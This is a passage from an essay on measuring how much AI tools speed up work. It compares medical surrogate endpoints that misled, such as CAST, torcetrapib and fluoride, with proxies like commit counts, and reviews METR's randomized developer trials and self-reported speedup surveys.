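That trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), tested the drugs under favourable conditions, because its researchers randomized only patients in whom the drugs could suppress the surrogate, extra heartbeats. NEJM Clinician's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

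Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so doctors had no early warning. An index built from everything they could observe in living patients probably would not have revealed the danger either.

Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol, and people with more HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks. The manufacturer's trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took a statin, which lowers the harmful LDL cholesterol, and a randomly chosen group also took torcetrapib. After a year, that group's HDL had risen by 72% and its LDL had fallen by 25%. But major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, were 25% more frequent than on the statin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 119%. The trial was supposed to follow patients for four and a half years,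 but it ended after a median of 550 days, as NEJM Clinician reports. A forecaster who had combined HDL and LDL into one index would have predicted a benefit more confidently than one who used HDL alone, and would have made a larger error.

Sodium fluoride makes bone denser, and dense bones usually break less often. In a four-year trial, researchers gave fluoride or a placebo to 202 women with osteoporosis and previous spinal fractures. Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and by 12% at the neck of the thigh bone. Yet the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 on placebo.

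Only 135 of the women finished the trial, so its result calls for caution, but *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) pooled several trials and found the same pattern. Fluoride increased spinal bone density without preventing spinal fractures, and higher doses led to more fractures elsewhere.

The researchers who ran the four-year trial had suspected that the new bone might be weaker. Density measures the amount of bone, but strength also depends on the bone's quality, much as the value of software depends on more than the number of commits.

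### Cancer drugs and survival

Such reversals are rarer in cancer research, where surrogates that mislead usually exaggerate a benefit or suggest one that never arrives. Researchers often measure the response rate, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrink, or progression-free survival, which is how long patients live without their disease getting worse. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval based on such surrogates, provided that the manufacturer runs a further trial to confirm the benefit.

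*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed up 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By late 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of the uses and no survival benefit for 30. The effect on survival was still unknown for the other 33. The FDA had converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, but only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival. It converted the other 26 on the basis of surrogates, which had also been the basis for their accelerated approval.

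The success rate is 30% across all 90 uses, but 47% across the 57 with an answer. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) cites an earlier review that put it at only 14%. The benefits were also uneven. In Naci and colleagues' model of older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, three approvals accounted for 68% of the years of life that early access added. A surrogate can therefore have a good average record because of a few very good drugs.

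Drug companies have come to rely more on surrogates. Survival was the main endpoint in 40% of trials between 2006 and 2010 and in 18.7% between 2021 and 2025, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

*Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)* (Rahimzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the size of the exaggeration. It covers 241 randomized trials of 102 drugs, and 194 of the trials reported survival, progression and serious side effects. It summarises the effects as hazard ratios, where 0.55 means the event happened at 55% of the rate in the control group. The last column below is the relative effect from the previous section, here the logarithm of the hazard ratio for survival divided by the logarithm of the hazard ratio for progression.

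| Trials | Progression or recurrence | Death | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 194 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Ovarian cancer | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Head and neck cancer | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Targeted drugs | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Checkpoint inhibitors | 0.72 | 0.71 | 1.04 |

The drugs cut the rate of progression or recurrence by 45% and the death rate by 24%, while serious side effects became 26% more common. Part of the gap may arise because patients in the control group often switch to the new drug or another treatment once their disease progresses, which narrows the difference in survival. Many of the survival figures were also early, taken at the time of approval. Even so, someone who read the progression figure as a survival figure would have expected nearly twice the measured reduction in the death rate.

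### A search engine that got worse and earned more

Online services can run much larger experiments than medicine can, but their proxies also mislead them. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug showed users very poor results. Bing's executives judged its long-term progress by its share of all searches and its revenue per search. In the experiment, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

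Users who couldn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more advertisements, which now looked relevant next to the bad results. To see why the query count misled them, Kohavi and colleagues split it into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after half an hour without activity. Suppose a bug raises queries per session by 16% because people have to try again, and lowers sessions per user by 5% because some of them search elsewhere. Total queries still rise by about 10% (1.16 × 0.95 ≈ 1.10), although it is the drop in sessions that reflects what users think of the service.

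Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key metric for evaluating Bing experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back. The number of users is uninformative because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session is ambiguous because a fall can mean that people found an answer quickly or gave up.

This evidence is weaker than the medical evidence in one respect. Researchers in CAST counted deaths, while Kohavi and colleagues argued that customers would eventually leave a worse search engine but did not measure whether they did. Their conclusion is still hard to doubt, because rejecting it would imply that Microsoft should have made its search results worse on purpose.

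### How surrogates fail

DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, reprints a diagram that he and Thomas Fleming published in 1996 to explain such failures. A surrogate has the best chance of being valid when the disease affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and the treatment affects the outcome only through that same chain. Fleming and DeMets identified four departures from this ideal:

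- *The surrogate is off the causal path.* It is a by-product of the disease, and changing it does nothing for the patient.
- *The disease has other paths to the outcome.* The treatment blocks only the path that runs through the surrogate, so the surrogate exaggerates the benefit.
- *The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate.* The surrogate then understates the benefit or misses it.
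- *The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease.* These may include harms that the surrogate doesn't register.

Extra heartbeats may well be a by-product of a damaged heart. If so, they are off the causal path to death, and suppressing them would achieve nothing. That would explain a useless treatment, but not the excess deaths in CAST, which the drugs themselves must have caused. The obvious explanation is that the drugs provoked lethal rhythms while suppressing minor ones, although the investigators reported that they did not know the mechanism.

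The same reasoning applies to torcetrapib, which affected more than cholesterol. It raised blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg on average and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger increases in blood pressure had lower death rates than those with smaller ones. This is evidence against blood pressure as the cause of the harm, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody randomized patients to a large or small increase and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The investigators also suggested that aldosterone or the way torcetrapib raises HDL might be responsible, but they reached no firm conclusion. Raising HDL may also not protect patients, since two later drugs of the same type, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, raised it without reducing cardiovascular events.

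Fluoride is a clearer case of harm that the surrogate missed. Bone density does affect fracture risk, but fluoride appears to have weakened the bone it added. It also reduced density by 4% in the shaft of a forearm bone, a loss that measuring only the spine would have missed.

Cancer drugs can fail in several of these ways at once. A drug may hold back a tumour for a few months without changing what happens after the tumour starts growing again, and it may cause serious side effects. By contrast, DeMets and colleagues argue that the benefits of checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours, often come late, so early measures of tumour size or progression miss some of them.

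The Bing bug fits the scheme more loosely because it involves no disease. Query counts normally rise when people like a search engine and use it more often, but they also rise when people struggle to find what they want. The bug raised Bing's count only in the second way, by making each search harder.

DeMets's list of failed surrogates also includes one that made a treatment look worse than it was. Tight control of blood sugar in diabetes at first increased microaneurysms, small bulges in blood vessels, but benefited patients in the long run. A forecaster who corrected every proxy downwards would have misjudged this treatment.

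### Surrogates that held

Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate that works. Some drugs lower it by making the kidneys remove more salt and water, some by relaxing the blood vessels and others by slowing the heart. Across many trials, patients on these drugs have had fewer strokes. The variety of drugs matters as much as the number of trials, because each type has its own side effects. If several types prevent strokes when they lower blood pressure, the lower pressure is probably responsible, and the side effects are probably too small to cancel the benefit.

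The justification for HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, is even simpler, because the virus causes the disease and a drug that stops it from multiplying acts on the cause. Before regulators relied on viral load, researchers also compared changes in it with rates of AIDS and death in trials of antiviral drugs. By contrast, DeMets lists the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, among the failures, because treatment increased the count without an effect on AIDS.

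*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* separates the biological reason a surrogate should work from the strength of the trial evidence that it does. Most of the failed surrogates had a good biological rationale. Doctors could plausibly explain how extra heartbeats might lead to sudden death, and had records in which the two went together, but they lacked trials that had measured both. DeMets and colleagues ask for both biological and trial evidence because nobody fully understands how a disease or a drug works.

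They also count cancer recurrence as a validated surrogate when colon cancer is treated with fluorouracil-based chemotherapy after surgery. Many other surrogates fall in between. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* examines treatments aimed at a small number of secondary tumours. Across 18 randomized trials, the effects on progression-free survival and on survival had a correlation of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91). The estimated surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.79, so a treatment would have to cut the rate of progression or death by at least 21% before one could predict a gain in survival.

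Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care would not call that surrogate reliable. It counts a surrogate as highly reliable only if the whole confidence interval for the correlation is at or above 0.85, and as invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70. An interval of 0.64 to 0.91 meets neither condition, so eighteen randomized trials were not enough to establish whether the surrogate is reliable.

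### One class of treatment at a time

The Swiss figures show how badly a surrogate can mislead when researchers carry it from one class of drug to another. Targeted drugs, which block particular molecules that a tumour needs, have a relative effect of 0.41 in the table. If a forecaster applied that figure to a checkpoint inhibitor with a hazard ratio of 0.72 for progression, the predicted hazard ratio for death would be 0.72 raised to the power 0.41, or about 0.87. That is a 13% reduction in the death rate, but the actual average reduction was 29%. A forecaster who instead applied the checkpoint inhibitors' relative effect to targeted drugs would have predicted a 53% reduction in the death rate, when the true figure was 26%.

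The ratio near 1 for checkpoint inhibitors is an average, and it can occur even when the effects on progression and survival differ in individual trials. DeMets and colleagues discuss a review by Ritchie and others of 24 trials of these drugs, in which the correlation between the effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival was 0.42. The correlation for response rate was 0.57. Both estimates were imprecise, but neither would justify choosing between two checkpoint inhibitors by how long they delay progression.

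Ovarian cancer gives a reason to re-examine even a surrogate that has passed a demanding test. Time to progression passed one in the older chemotherapy trials that Buyse and colleagues analysed, but in the Swiss data ovarian cancer has the lowest relative effect in the table. These results don't strictly conflict, because a surrogate can predict well even if the effect on survival is always a quarter of the effect on progression. But we can't tell from the older trials whether the ratio between the two effects stayed the same when the drugs changed.

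A surrogate is valid for a class of drugs because drugs in a class usually share a mechanism, and therefore the same effects on the outcome that bypass the surrogate. But one drug may still have a harm that the others lack, and DeMets warns that success for one drug does not guarantee success for the next. The prostate cancer review that cites the German rules also calls for researchers to validate surrogates separately for each stage of treatment.

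A surrogate's failure is no easier to generalize than its success. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied CAST's result too broadly. The trial enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors then avoided flecainide in people with quite different heart conditions, for whom the review finds no direct evidence of the same danger.

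### Where the comparison with AI tools is weak

These cases are a poor guide to how often proxies for AI uplift will fail. DeMets compiled his list to warn against surrogates, and people remember CAST because its result was shocking. The reviews of cancer drugs are more representative, but they cover only approved drugs, most of which had already done well on a surrogate.

AI proxies are also harder to validate because the outcomes they stand in for are harder to measure. Two managers may disagree about what a month of software work was worth, whereas doctors can agree on whether a patient has died. An error in measuring the outcome can then look like a failure of the proxy.

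Unlike patients, who can't adjust their extra heartbeats, people at work can also change their behavior in response to a measure. Kohavi and colleagues mention that many Bing projects had incentives to increase query share and revenue. Developers who know that their manager counts commits can split their work into smaller commits, with or without AI. The link between a proxy and value may therefore weaken once people start to use the proxy, even if the link was sound when researchers tested it.

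The biggest difference is how fast AI changes. Flecainide is the same molecule it was in 1989, so cardiologists can still learn from a trial from that year, but AI models change within months. If it takes a year to learn what a piece of work was worth, the models in the study will be out of date before the results arrive, and pooling many such studies will mix several generations of tools.

The medical evidence doesn't settle whether a new AI model is more like a higher dose of the same drug or a new class of drug. If the model does the same kind of work faster, an old relationship between commits and value might still hold. If developers start handing over whole projects instead of asking for short passages of code, the change looks more like the move from chemotherapy to checkpoint inhibitors, and the earlier trials would be weak evidence of its effect.

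AI researchers have an easier task than medical researchers in some respects. They can randomize jobs that take hours, whereas a survival trial takes years, and they can usually undo a bad decision about a coding tool. They can also inspect the code to see whether the extra output is dashboards or something a customer will use, while the doctors in CAST could not see what the drugs were doing to their patients' hearts.

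## Randomized studies of developers working with AI

Software developers are convenient subjects for randomized trials because much of their work comes in tasks that take a few hours. Researchers can randomly choose which developers get AI, or which tasks they may use it for. The first trials tested assistants that complete a line or a function as the programmer types, and they found large productivity gains. METR's trial in early 2025 found a loss. When METR tried to repeat the trial later that year, so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR couldn't trust the result.

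### The first trials

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server. A randomly chosen group with access to GitHub Copilot, a code-completion assistant, took 71 minutes on average, while the others took 161. The 55.8% reduction in time corresponds to an uplift of about 2.3, though the confidence interval for the reduction ran from 21% to 89%.

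*How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an internal Google trial in which 96 engineers did a task closer to their normal work. Engineers with AI features took about 21% less time, an uplift of about 1.27, again with a wide interval.

Giving every developer the same task makes the comparison simple, but the measured effect of AI then depends on the task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that building a basic web server is unlike most software work. The server's code also probably resembles much of the code the models were trained on, which gives AI an advantage it wouldn't have on an unusual problem.

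Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third firm. The firms gave Copilot to randomly selected developers, who did their ordinary work rather than set tasks. Across nearly 5,000 developers, those who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that a colleague normally reviews before they are added.

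That result is the most realistic of the three, but its outcome is a proxy. Because the firms assigned access at random, the assistant very probably caused the extra pull requests. The count doesn't show what they were worth. If developers had split their work into smaller pieces, so that the average pull request was worth 20% less, 26% more pull requests would have added almost no value (1.26 × 0.8 ≈ 1.01). Becker and colleagues raise the same objection to this study and two others, which between them found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, commits or pull requests.

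### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted to study real tasks using an outcome that AI could not inflate. They had developers describe each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use, then measured how long the task took. Writing longer code or splitting the job into more commits would not improve a developer's result on this measure.

METR recruited 16 experienced developers, most with over a decade in the profession, to work on large open-source projects. Earlier studies had tended to find that AI helps less experienced workers most, and few had looked at experts. On average, these developers had worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 commits. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and the 246 tasks took about two hours each,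 so their time alone cost about $74,000.

Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then assigned each task to one condition, which left 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. On the AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but not generative AI, including autocomplete based on a language model. Developers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including time on changes requested by a reviewer.

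The simplest estimate divides the average time on AI-allowed tasks by the average time on the rest. By that calculation, tasks took 34% longer with AI. But the coin flips had given the AI condition slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that has roughly this form:

log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI is allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

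Here b measures the effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast. The developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment can't have influenced them, and the forecasts were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The estimate of b was about 0.17, so allowing AI multiplied the time taken by e^0.17, or 1.19. This is a 19% increase, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, and corresponds to an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted that AI would save nearly 40% of the time, and the developers themselves still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%.

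The 19% slowdown is the effect of allowing developers to use AI. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers didn't use AI on 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed. If being allowed to use AI made no difference to those tasks, and they were otherwise like the rest, AI must have added about 23% to the time developers spent on the tasks where they did use it (0.164 × 1 + 0.836 × 1.23 ≈ 1.19). A company deciding whether to buy the tool would want the 19% figure, since its staff wouldn't always use the tool either.

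### Why experienced developers were slower

The slowdown is odd because the developers were free to ignore AI. If they had known when it would slow them down, they could have avoided it on those tasks and done no worse than before. So either they misjudged it or they had some reason other than speed for using it. There is evidence for both. They expected AI to save them time and continued to think it did, and some said that working with AI took less effort even if it wasn't quicker. If so, measuring hours would leave out part of its value to them.

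Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: overoptimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the models' unreliability, and the models' lack of the unwritten knowledge that regular contributors have about how a project works. AI slowed developers more on kinds of tasks they already knew well. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI-written code.

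The recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They were also idle somewhat more often.

These explanations are less certain than the slowdown itself. The study had 246 tasks, so comparisons between subgroups use small samples. A search through 20 explanations is also likely to turn up a few by chance. Becker and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. Still, if familiarity and project size were among the causes, the slowdown shouldn't apply to someone starting a small project or working in an unfamiliar codebase. The researchers say their findings are consistent with large speedups in those settings.

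### Objections to the trial

METR studied only sixteen developers and found them partly through its own professional contacts. The interval also comes close to including no effect, so a reader could reasonably conclude that AI made little difference to these developers. The data give much less support to their belief that AI saved them 20% of their time, since a saving that large is far outside the interval.

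A second objection is that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before the trial. But METR gave everyone basic training, and developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount to those who hadn't. Developers also didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with the editor. This is evidence against a quick learning effect, but it doesn't rule out one that takes hundreds of hours.

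Developers wrote more code per task when they had AI, so some of the added time may have gone into extra features or tests. However, developers who reported that AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Reviewers' requests also took about as much time to deal with in both conditions, so the review process gave little sign of a difference in quality.

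Participants reported their own hours and knew which condition they were in. Some said they used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment about AI, though they slowed down about as much as those who used it normally. For the detailed analysis of recordings, METR discarded tasks whose reported and recorded times differed by more than 20%.

These objections don't overturn the result for its time and setting, but the result's age is a bigger problem. Becker and colleagues wrote that more reliable models could well speed up the same developers, and that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution while neglecting the tests and documentation. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* still calls the trial the best evidence available on developer productivity, but also describes a growing feeling that newer models make developers at least 50%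 faster. It says the measurements are unlikely to be repeated because AI is now so widely used.

### The late-2025 follow-up

METR began trying to repeat its first trial in August 2025, using the same basic design. Developers described their tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, with a median of ten years' experience. They supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete whole tasks with little supervision.

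METR (2026) reports separate results for returning and new developers. The table lists these results alongside those from the first trial, with each change in time converted into an uplift.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
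| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both of the later intervals include zero change, so neither group's result alone establishes that AI helped. The change between the two trials is more informative. The time ratio fell from 1.19 for the original developers to 0.82 for the returning ones, a drop of 31%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 50% if we treat the two estimates as independent. Chance alone would not easily produce a drop that large. But the ten who returned were not randomly selected from the original sixteen, and some of their tasks and working habits had changed.

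METR itself warned against relying on these figures. It thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster. Others repeated the 18% figure without this warning. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains of posts that presented it as a new finding of a productivity boost.

The main problem was selection. An increasing share of developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial lost the people who expected AI to help them most. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after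 getting used to taking an Uber.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A developer who stands to lose a day by working without AI may accept that loss for $150 an hour but not for $50, so the cut probably made the selection worse. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time and cannot cleanly separate their effects.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Randomization can't correct for this because developers abandon tasks after assignment. If they abandon the longest tasks when they have to work without AI, the tasks they do finish make work without AI look faster than it is.

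Agents also made time harder to measure. Suppose a developer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 90 minutes while it runs, and spends another 15 minutes checking the result. The task took two hours by the clock but only half an hour of the developer's attention. If it would have taken two hours by hand, the uplift is 1 measured by clock time and 4 measured by attention. Participants who ran several agents at once told METR they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

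### What the withheld tasks do to the estimate

A small example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by only 5% on six of them, to 1.9 hours each, and by 75% on the other four, to half an hour each. The developer keeps some or all of those four tasks out of the trial, and the trial measures the rest without error.

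| Tasks that enter the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 13.4 | 33% | 1.49 |
| Eight (two held back) | 16 | 12.4 | 22.5% | 1.29 |
| Six (four held back) | 12 | 11.4 | 5% | 1.05 |

A perfectly run trial could therefore find a saving of 5% when the true figure was 33%. Recruiting more developers who chose their tasks this way would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting the error.

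METR's figure of 30% to 50% refers to developers who held back *some* tasks, which is milder than every developer holding back the best ones. If 40% of developers in the example withhold all four and the rest withhold nothing, the trial measures a saving of 25%, or an uplift of 1.33, which is still too low but not absurdly so. METR likewise says that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The example leaves out developers who never joined, who may have had the most to gain.

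We can also work backwards from METR's figure for new developers, a 4% time saving. If they withheld 40% of their workload, counted in hours without AI, and AI does those tasks ten times as fast, all the work together would take 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.1 ≈ 0.62 of the old time, an uplift of 1.6. Even if AI did the withheld tasks instantly, the uplift could not exceed about 1.7, because the other 60% of the work would take nearly as long as before.

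This limit applies only to work that developers would have done anyway. Suppose they now spend half of an eight-hour day on tasks they would never have attempted by hand, and AI makes them ten times as fast at those tasks. Those four hours produce what would once have taken 40. With the other four hours at the trial's small uplift, the day contains about 44 hours of work at the old pace, an uplift of 5.5. A measured saving of 4% is therefore compatible with an uplift of 1.6 on one mix of tasks and 5.5 on another. The increase in the value of the work would normally lie between the uplifts on the old and new mixes, according to the ordering in METR's note on task substitution. This concern is not just theoretical, because participants said they attempted different kinds of tasks now that they had agents.

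METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers, and the known selection effects mostly do make the estimate too low. However, some participants said that the quality of their code, tests or documentation differed between conditions. If they accepted lower standards with AI, some of the measured time saving came from doing worse work. If AI led them to write better tests, the time saving understates the benefit. A lower bound with such a wide interval is also of little use to a forecaster, who mostly needs to know how large the true effect might be.

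### Ways around the refusals

METR considered several new designs. It could run shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, which might persuade people to work without AI for a few days. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then have a reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, since they would risk losing AI altogether. The results would also be noisier, because developers would no longer be compared with themselves, and differences in skill and experience average out only across many people.

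*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes measuring uplift without a comparison group. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes a person with no AI, then measure how long it takes a person with the latest model. For instance, they might estimate that a programmer in 2022 would have needed 80 hours to write a basic JavaScript interpreter. Testing one new model on 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research.

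Estimating how long a task would have taken in 2022 takes little effort, but it makes half of the uplift ratio a guess. If the estimate for an interpreter is 80 hours but it would really have taken 40, an engineer who builds it with AI in one hour has an uplift of 40, not 80. Adding more tasks won't help if the estimates are all too high for the same reason. But the error cancels when researchers compare two models on the same tasks. If one model cuts the interpreter to four hours and its successor cuts it to two, the successor is twice as fast, however long the job would have taken in 2022.

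### One model against another

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes METR's most recent trial, a pilot that directly compared two AI models. Participants were randomly assigned to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose.)

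Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached after 8 hours. Dividing 8 by 4.4 gives an uplift of 1.8.

The design addresses most of the problems from 2025. Nobody has to work without AI, so AI enthusiasts have less reason to stay away. METR sets the task, so participants can't keep their favourite tasks out of the trial. Counting only participants' active time also keeps the measurement consistent when an agent works by itself for an hour.

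Using a single task limits how far the pilot's results generalize. However many people take part, a confidence interval based on differences between participants would not cover differences between tasks. Speeding up a script is real research engineering, but it has a clear numerical score that a model can use to check its work. Choosing which experiment to run has no such score, and the gap between the two models might be smaller or larger there. The pilot therefore measures speed uplift on one kind of research work, which is only part of researcher uplift.

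The meaning of the 1.8 figure also depends on how quickly progress slows during the eight hours. For example, participants with Opus might cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 50 by the end. If they improve it at a steady rate, the script will still take 72.5 minutes at 4.4 hours, when the Fable group has already reached 50, so the Fable group leads by 22.5 minutes. But if the Opus group has reached 52 minutes by then and struggles to remove the last two, the lead is only two minutes. The time ratio is 1.8 in both cases. When progress has nearly stopped, a slightly better result can look like a large time saving, and a slightly different target could change the ratio a lot.

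The pilot doesn't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. That uplift is 1.8 times the uplift from Opus 4.6, which is unknown. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 slowed them as much as the tools of early 2025 slowed METR's first participants, Fable 5 makes them only about 1.5 times as fast. We can't estimate the uplift from Opus 4.6 using the earlier trials, because they tested different models on different tasks.

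For some forecasts, the ratio between models is the more useful quantity. To tell whether AI research is speeding up, a forecaster needs to know how uplift changes from one generation to the next, and a series of such trials could show that without anyone giving up AI. However, active hours leave out the time and money that agents use while running unattended. If a newer model halves the human work but runs experiments for just as long, the researcher has more time for other things, but the result arrives little sooner.

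A long series of trials on one task would eventually fail for a different reason. Suppose someone can instruct a later model for five minutes and match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight hours. The measured uplift of 96 would be correct for that task. But by then researchers would spend almost none of their day on such tasks, so the trial would provide very little information about the work that still took up their time.

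## Self-reported speedups in surveys and staff polls

Trials cover a narrow range of work, so forecasters who want to know how AI affects a whole job often ask the people who do it. Their answers are useful only if they can tell how much AI helps them. The one direct check is METR's early 2025 trial, in which METR both asked developers about their speedup and measured it. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer. These figures correspond to a forecast uplift of 1.32, a remembered uplift of 1.25 and a measured uplift of 0.84.

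### Where the three numbers came from

The forecast summarises the estimates developers gave for each task before it was randomly assigned. For the estimate with AI, Becker and colleagues asked them to assume they would use AI "to the best of your ability".

The 20% comes from a single exit-interview question about how AI had changed the time taken on the study's tasks overall. Developers entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference. METR held the interviews between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some were probably judging AI's effect on work from more than a month before.

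The measured slowdown also relies on self-reports, since developers logged their own hours. If the logs are roughly right, the developers knew how long each task took but misjudged how long it would have taken in the other condition, which they never saw for that task. They had spent weeks switching between working with and without AI, which gave them a better basis for comparison than most survey respondents have, yet their estimate of AI's effect changed by only four percentage points. A 19% slowdown adds about 23 minutes to a two-hour task, which is easy to miss when some tasks take minutes and others take hours.

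### Why the gap is not a correction factor

Later surveys could be corrected for this gap in at least two ways, and the trial gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose a developer in 2026 reports working three times as fast with AI, which means taking 67% less time. Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their time savings by 39 percentage points, and subtracting that leaves a saving of 28%, or an uplift of about 1.4. But they also overstated their uplift by a factor of 1.25/0.84, or about 1.5, and dividing by that factor leaves an uplift of 2. The factor is also subject to chance error, and given the trial's confidence interval, it could be anything from about 1.3 to 1.7.

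The error may also have changed since the trial. Sixteen developers made it while using an AI code editor on large projects they knew very well. Someone who now hands an agent a day's work and gets it back in an hour is unlikely to be wrong that AI speeds them up, but could misjudge the size of the speedup by more than the trial's developers did. Publicity about the trial may have changed people's answers too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says the result surprised them and that they are now less confident when AI seems to speed up the work.

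METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same quantity. Comparisons across studies show a gap. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports self-reported gains and vendors' figures at the top of the range and independent measurements at the bottom, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. But these studies measured different things. Most of the relevant experiments also date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, so some of the gap is real improvement in the tools.

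### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. One question concerned speed, the difference AI makes to how long tasks take, and the median answer was 3x. Three others approached value from different directions:

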